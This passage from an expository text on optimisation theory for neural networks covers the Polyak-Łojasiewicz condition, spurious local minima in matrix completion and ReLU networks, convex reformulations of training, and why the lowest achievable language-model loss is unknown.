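The gradient can then be small only where the value is close to optimal, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a two-line proof that gradient descent then converges fast. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), as we saw for non-convex functions in general. By the PL condition, that is at least (μ/L)(f(x) − f*). So each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − μ/L of the gap:

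f(xₖ) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵏ (f(x₀) − f*).

The proof does not use convexity. Karimi and colleagues' example is x² + 3 sin²x, which is not convex but satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. Its curvature is at most 8, so the theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks by a factor of a million within about 3,500 steps. In practice it takes far fewer, and from x = 3, nine steps of size ⅛ reduce the value from 9.06 to less than 10⁻¹⁰.

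The condition cannot hold everywhere for a typical deep network, because, as Karimi and colleagues note, such networks have stationary points that are not optimal. It can still hold in the region that training passes through. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, replace the unknown f* by zero and ask only that

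‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μf(w)

for weights w in some region. They call this version PL*. If it holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, with a radius proportional to 1/μ, then the ball contains weights with zero loss and gradient descent converges to such weights. The switch to zero also makes the condition testable at a single point, since both sides are computable. *Fit without fear* (2021) suggests that the original condition saw little use in optimisation because nobody could check it that way.

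The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab − 1)². This is a chain of two units without ReLUs, trained to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The loss is 0 along the curve ab = 1. The midpoint of two nearby solutions on one branch of that curve lies off the curve and has positive loss, so the loss is not convex even in a tiny neighbourhood of a global minimum. But the squared length of the gradient is 4(a² + b²) times the loss, so PL* holds everywhere except near a = b = 0, which is a saddle where the loss is 1.

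With n examples, the *tangent kernel* takes the role of a² + b². It is an n × n table containing, for each pair of examples, the dot product of the gradients of the network's two outputs with respect to the weights. PL* holds with μ equal to the table's smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is zero if, for example, two gradients are identical, because any small change to the weights then moves both outputs equally. It is always zero if there are fewer weights than examples. In very wide networks the table hardly changes near the starting point, so if its smallest eigenvalue is well above zero at the start, it stays that way. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss.

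The theorem does not cover every large model. Liu and colleagues point out that models with billions of weights often train on so much data that no exact fit may exist. They conjecture that such models behave as if an exact fit existed for most of training, until the loss is small.

### A landscape without spurious minima

For some non-convex learning problems, researchers have proved that every local optimum is also a global optimum. The best-known case is *matrix completion*, which underlies many recommender systems. The task is to fill in a large table of numbers, such as film ratings, when most entries are missing, assuming that a few hidden factors explain the table.

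*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2016) studies how to recover the missing entries of a symmetric d × d matrix M = ZZᵀ, where Z has only r columns. The method looks for a matrix X of the same shape as Z that minimises the sum of squared differences between M and XXᵀ over the known entries, plus a penalty on rows of X that grow too large. The result assumes that each entry is known independently with the same probability and that no row of Z is much larger than the rest. If the known fraction is large enough, which for fixed r means a constant multiple of (log d)ᶜ/d for some constant c, then with high probability XXᵀ = M at every local minimum. Gradient descent from a random start therefore recovers the missing entries.

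The proof is easiest to follow when all entries are known and Z is a single column z with norm 1. Let x be a local minimum.

1. The gradient is zero, and its dot product with x gives (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The curvature in the direction z is not negative, which gives ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1. Since (x·z)² ≤ ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ ⅓.
3. The dot product of the gradient with z gives (x·z)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. By the first two steps x·z is not zero, so ‖x‖ = 1.
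4. Then (x·z)² = 1, so x is z or −z, and both reproduce M.

Every step of the argument concerns a sum over the table's entries. A random sample of the entries gives nearly the same sums after rescaling, so the argument still holds, with small errors, when most entries are missing.

An unlucky pattern of missing entries can create spurious minima when a low-rank table is completed by factorization. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs problems with n × n tables of rank r that have at least 2ⁿ⁻²ʳ − 1 essentially different spurious minima, even though the known entries determine the whole table.

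### Spurious minima in small ReLU networks

Many researchers hoped for a similar theorem about ReLU networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) tested a very favourable case. A "target" network adds up the outputs of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and a second network of the same type, with n units, learns to imitate it. The inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. The loss is half the expected squared error over all possible inputs, which has an exact formula, so the data are in effect unlimited and free of noise. When n is at least k, the lowest possible loss is 0.

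For each pair of sizes up to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points until the gradient was almost zero. Where the loss was clearly above zero, they used a program free of rounding errors to check that the curvature was positive in every direction and that a true local minimum lay close by. In every verified case, that minimum was within 0.000002 of the point where gradient descent stopped.

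| Units in the target, k | Runs trapped with k units | Runs trapped with k + 1 units |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

When a network with 20 units was trained to match a target network with 20 units, 94% of runs got stuck in a local minimum that was not global. No runs got stuck when the trained network had at least two more units than the target, though Safran and Shamir note that larger networks might still have such minima.

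In one six-unit network trapped at a local minimum, five of the units each come close to matching one target unit. The sixth should match the remaining target but points away from it, and the other five compensate by all leaning slightly towards that target. Moving any unit a little makes the fit worse.

The spurious minima are common but not very bad. For k = 20 the trapped runs had an average loss of 0.033, while always predicting the average output would give a loss of about 3.4. The trapped networks therefore explain about 99% of the variation in the target's output.

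Spare units also help in the two-example network from the start of this section. If the weights start small with random signs and the steps are small, a run gets trapped only when all the signs agree. On average, this happens in one run in 2 with two units and one run in 512 with ten.

### Training as a convex problem

A spare-unit argument shows that training is likely to succeed, but doesn't certify a particular run. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gives a convex problem with exactly the same optimal value as training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay. On a fixed data set, each hidden unit is on for some examples and off for the rest, so there are finitely many possible on-off patterns. Once a unit's pattern is fixed, its output is linear in its weights. The convex problem gives each pattern its own weight vectors and uses linear constraints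 to keep them consistent with the pattern. It penalises the lengths of these vectors instead of the squared weights, and this drives most of the vectors to exactly zero. Each remaining vector becomes one hidden unit. The two optimal values are equal if the network has enough hidden units, and one more than the number of examples is always enough.

The dual problem yields lower bounds. Let α be a unit's output weight and u its vector of input weights, and let the objective be half the squared errors plus β/2 times the sum of all squared weights. Choose a number vᵢ for each example so that

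|v₁max(0, u·x₁) + … + vₙmax(0, u·xₙ)| ≤ β for every u of length 1.

For any network with output fᵢ on example i and correct answer yᵢ, half the squared error is at least vᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ) − vᵢ²/2, because ½(yᵢ − fᵢ − vᵢ)² can't be negative. Each unit's penalty, β/2 times (‖u‖² + α²), is at least β‖u‖|α|. By the condition on v, the penalties of all the units together are therefore at least v₁f₁ + … + vₙfₙ. Adding the two bounds cancels the outputs:

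objective ≥ (v₁y₁ − v₁²/2) + … + (vₙyₙ − vₙ²/2).

In the two-example problem with trainable output weights and β = 0.1, the best choice is v₁ = v₂ = 0.1, which gives a lower bound of 0.19. A network with one unit for each example and outputs of 0.9 reaches this bound, so it is a global optimum. A run in which both units respond only to x = 1 gets stuck at 0.595. Its loss curve can't show that this is not the global minimum, but the bound shows that the gap is at most 0.405, and the better network shows that it is exactly that. Pilanci and Ergen note that the dual can bound the gap of any two-layer network in this way, including one from ordinary training.

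The amount of computation depends on the number of patterns. With 1,000 examples, there are at most 2,000 patterns for two inputs, about a million for three, and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten. The method runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, or more precisely with the rank of the data. Pilanci and Ergen point out that no method can avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP.

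Users therefore sample some patterns at random and solve the smaller convex problem. This often finds better weights than gradient descent, but the certificate then covers only the sampled patterns. If the sample for the two-example problem contains only the pattern "on for x = 1", the smaller problem has optimal value 0.595, and its dual proves that no lower value is possible with that pattern alone. The optimal value for the full network is 0.405 lower.

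Recent work has widened the class of networks without removing this limit:

- *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of patterns and makes exact training feasible on larger data sets.
- *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) covers networks whose units send pulses over time. With enough units, all 2ⁿ patterns on n examples can occur, so the method samples them, and its bound on the resulting loss of optimality applies only to shallow networks.
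- *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) covers deep networks without ReLUs. The convex problem lives on a set related to the copositive matrices, so its convexity doesn't make it easy, and a standard regression method already finds the optimum.
- *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) studies dual certificates for networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer.

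For deeper networks, the reformulations require many parallel subnetworks that share only their inputs and the final sum. An ordinary deep network, in which every layer feeds the next, doesn't have this structure.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) applies convex optimization to large language models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Its method, COALA, keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small two-layer network on top to predict which of two answers people prefer. The last stage of training changes only the small network's output weights, which is a convex problem. COALA needed as little as 17.6% of the computation of a standard method that adjusts the whole model. The guarantee of optimality covers only the small network, not the eight billion weights below it.

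### Language models have an unknown floor

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss, the *cross-entropy*, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. On new text, the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the text + penalty for wrong probabilities.

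A language model's expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. The *entropy* measures how unpredictable the text is, even to a reader who knows the exact probability of every continuation. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only for a model with exactly those probabilities. The entropy is therefore the lowest possible expected loss, but nobody knows its value for human writing.

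We can't tell from the loss alone whether a model is the best possible. Suppose a text is a series of coin tosses, and a model gives heads and tails probability ½ each. Its loss is 0.693 whether or not the coin is fair. If the coin is fair, the entropy is also 0.693 and the model is perfect. If heads comes up 70% of the time, the entropy is 0.611, so the loss is 0.082 above the minimum. We could estimate the coin's bias by counting heads, but most long passages of text occur only once, so we can't estimate their probabilities by counting.

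Every model's expected loss on new text is an upper bound on the entropy, but proving a lower bound would require ruling out every better predictor. For example, the digits of π look random, and a model that treats them as uniformly random has a loss of 2.30 nats per digit, but a program that computes π predicts them almost perfectly.

On a fixed training text, the lowest possible loss can be below the entropy, because a large enough network could memorise the text. Zero is still a valid lower bound, but it is too weak to be useful when the loss stays well above zero.

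*Scaling laws* seem to offer an estimate. These are curves fitted to the losses of models of different sizes, often of the form

loss = E + A/Nᵇ,

where N is the number of weights. The constant E, the loss that the curve approaches as N grows, goes by the name *irreducible loss*. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights have losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2. The curve through these points has E = 1.75. If the last loss were 2.19 instead, E would be 1.68, and if it were 2.21, E would be 1.81. An error of 0.01 in one measurement moves the "floor" by roughly six times as much. Even perfect measurements would not make E a lower bound. The curve describes models that somebody has already trained with a particular design and method, and a better design could fall below it.

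### Does anyone need the best weights?

One answer is that it doesn't matter, because the purpose of training is to perform well on new data. The clearest evidence comes from the experiments with random labels, in which networks reached zero training error, the lowest possible, but did no better than chance on new images. The same networks trained on the true labels also reached very low training error and did well, so training error alone doesn't show which networks will perform well on new data.

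A large network usually has many global optima, and they behave differently on new inputs. If its units can have constant terms, a network can fit the two examples at x = 1 and x = −1 by always outputting 1 or by outputting |x|. Both have zero loss, but at x = 3 the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. Certifying that either is optimal does not show which is right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses an observation from 2015 that error on new data can keep falling as networks grow past the size at which they fit the training data perfectly. Extra size cannot improve the training error at that point, so the benefit must come from which optimum the method finds. Bertschinger and colleagues also note that their hardness theorem has no direct implications for how hard it is to learn to predict new data.

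This argument is weaker when the training loss closely tracks performance on new data. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the loss was an average over all possible inputs, so when a network got stuck in a poor local minimum, its excess loss was exactly how much worse it did on new inputs. Language models are often close to this situation. If a model sees most of its training text only once, its loss on each passage, measured before it learns from that passage, is a loss on new text. If that loss is higher than it needs to be, the model predicts new text worse than it could.

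Knowing the optimal value would also help explain why a network performs poorly. Either the training method failed to find good weights or no good weights exist for that network, and the two problems have different remedies. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* gives this as a reason for calculating the optimal value.

*Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) proposes a partial substitute for a certificate of optimality, and it works for any network. The method keeps the training objective fixed and builds alternative networks of the same type, for example by solving exactly for the last layer's weights or by restarting part of the training. If the trained network has a loss of J and an alternative has a loss of B, the gap between J and the lowest possible loss is at least J − B, which anyone can check by evaluating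 both networks. Failing to find a better alternative does not by itself give an upper bound on the gap. The paper constructs a ReLU network whose last layer is repeatedly optimal during training, even though the network as a whole converges to a point that is not optimal.

An upper bound on the gap requires a proof that the alternatives cover every direction in which the outputs could improve. Researchers obtained one for a ResNet-18, an image network, on a task whose optimal value they knew. Eight kinds of alternative covered all 240 output directions they examined, and the resulting bounds were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap.
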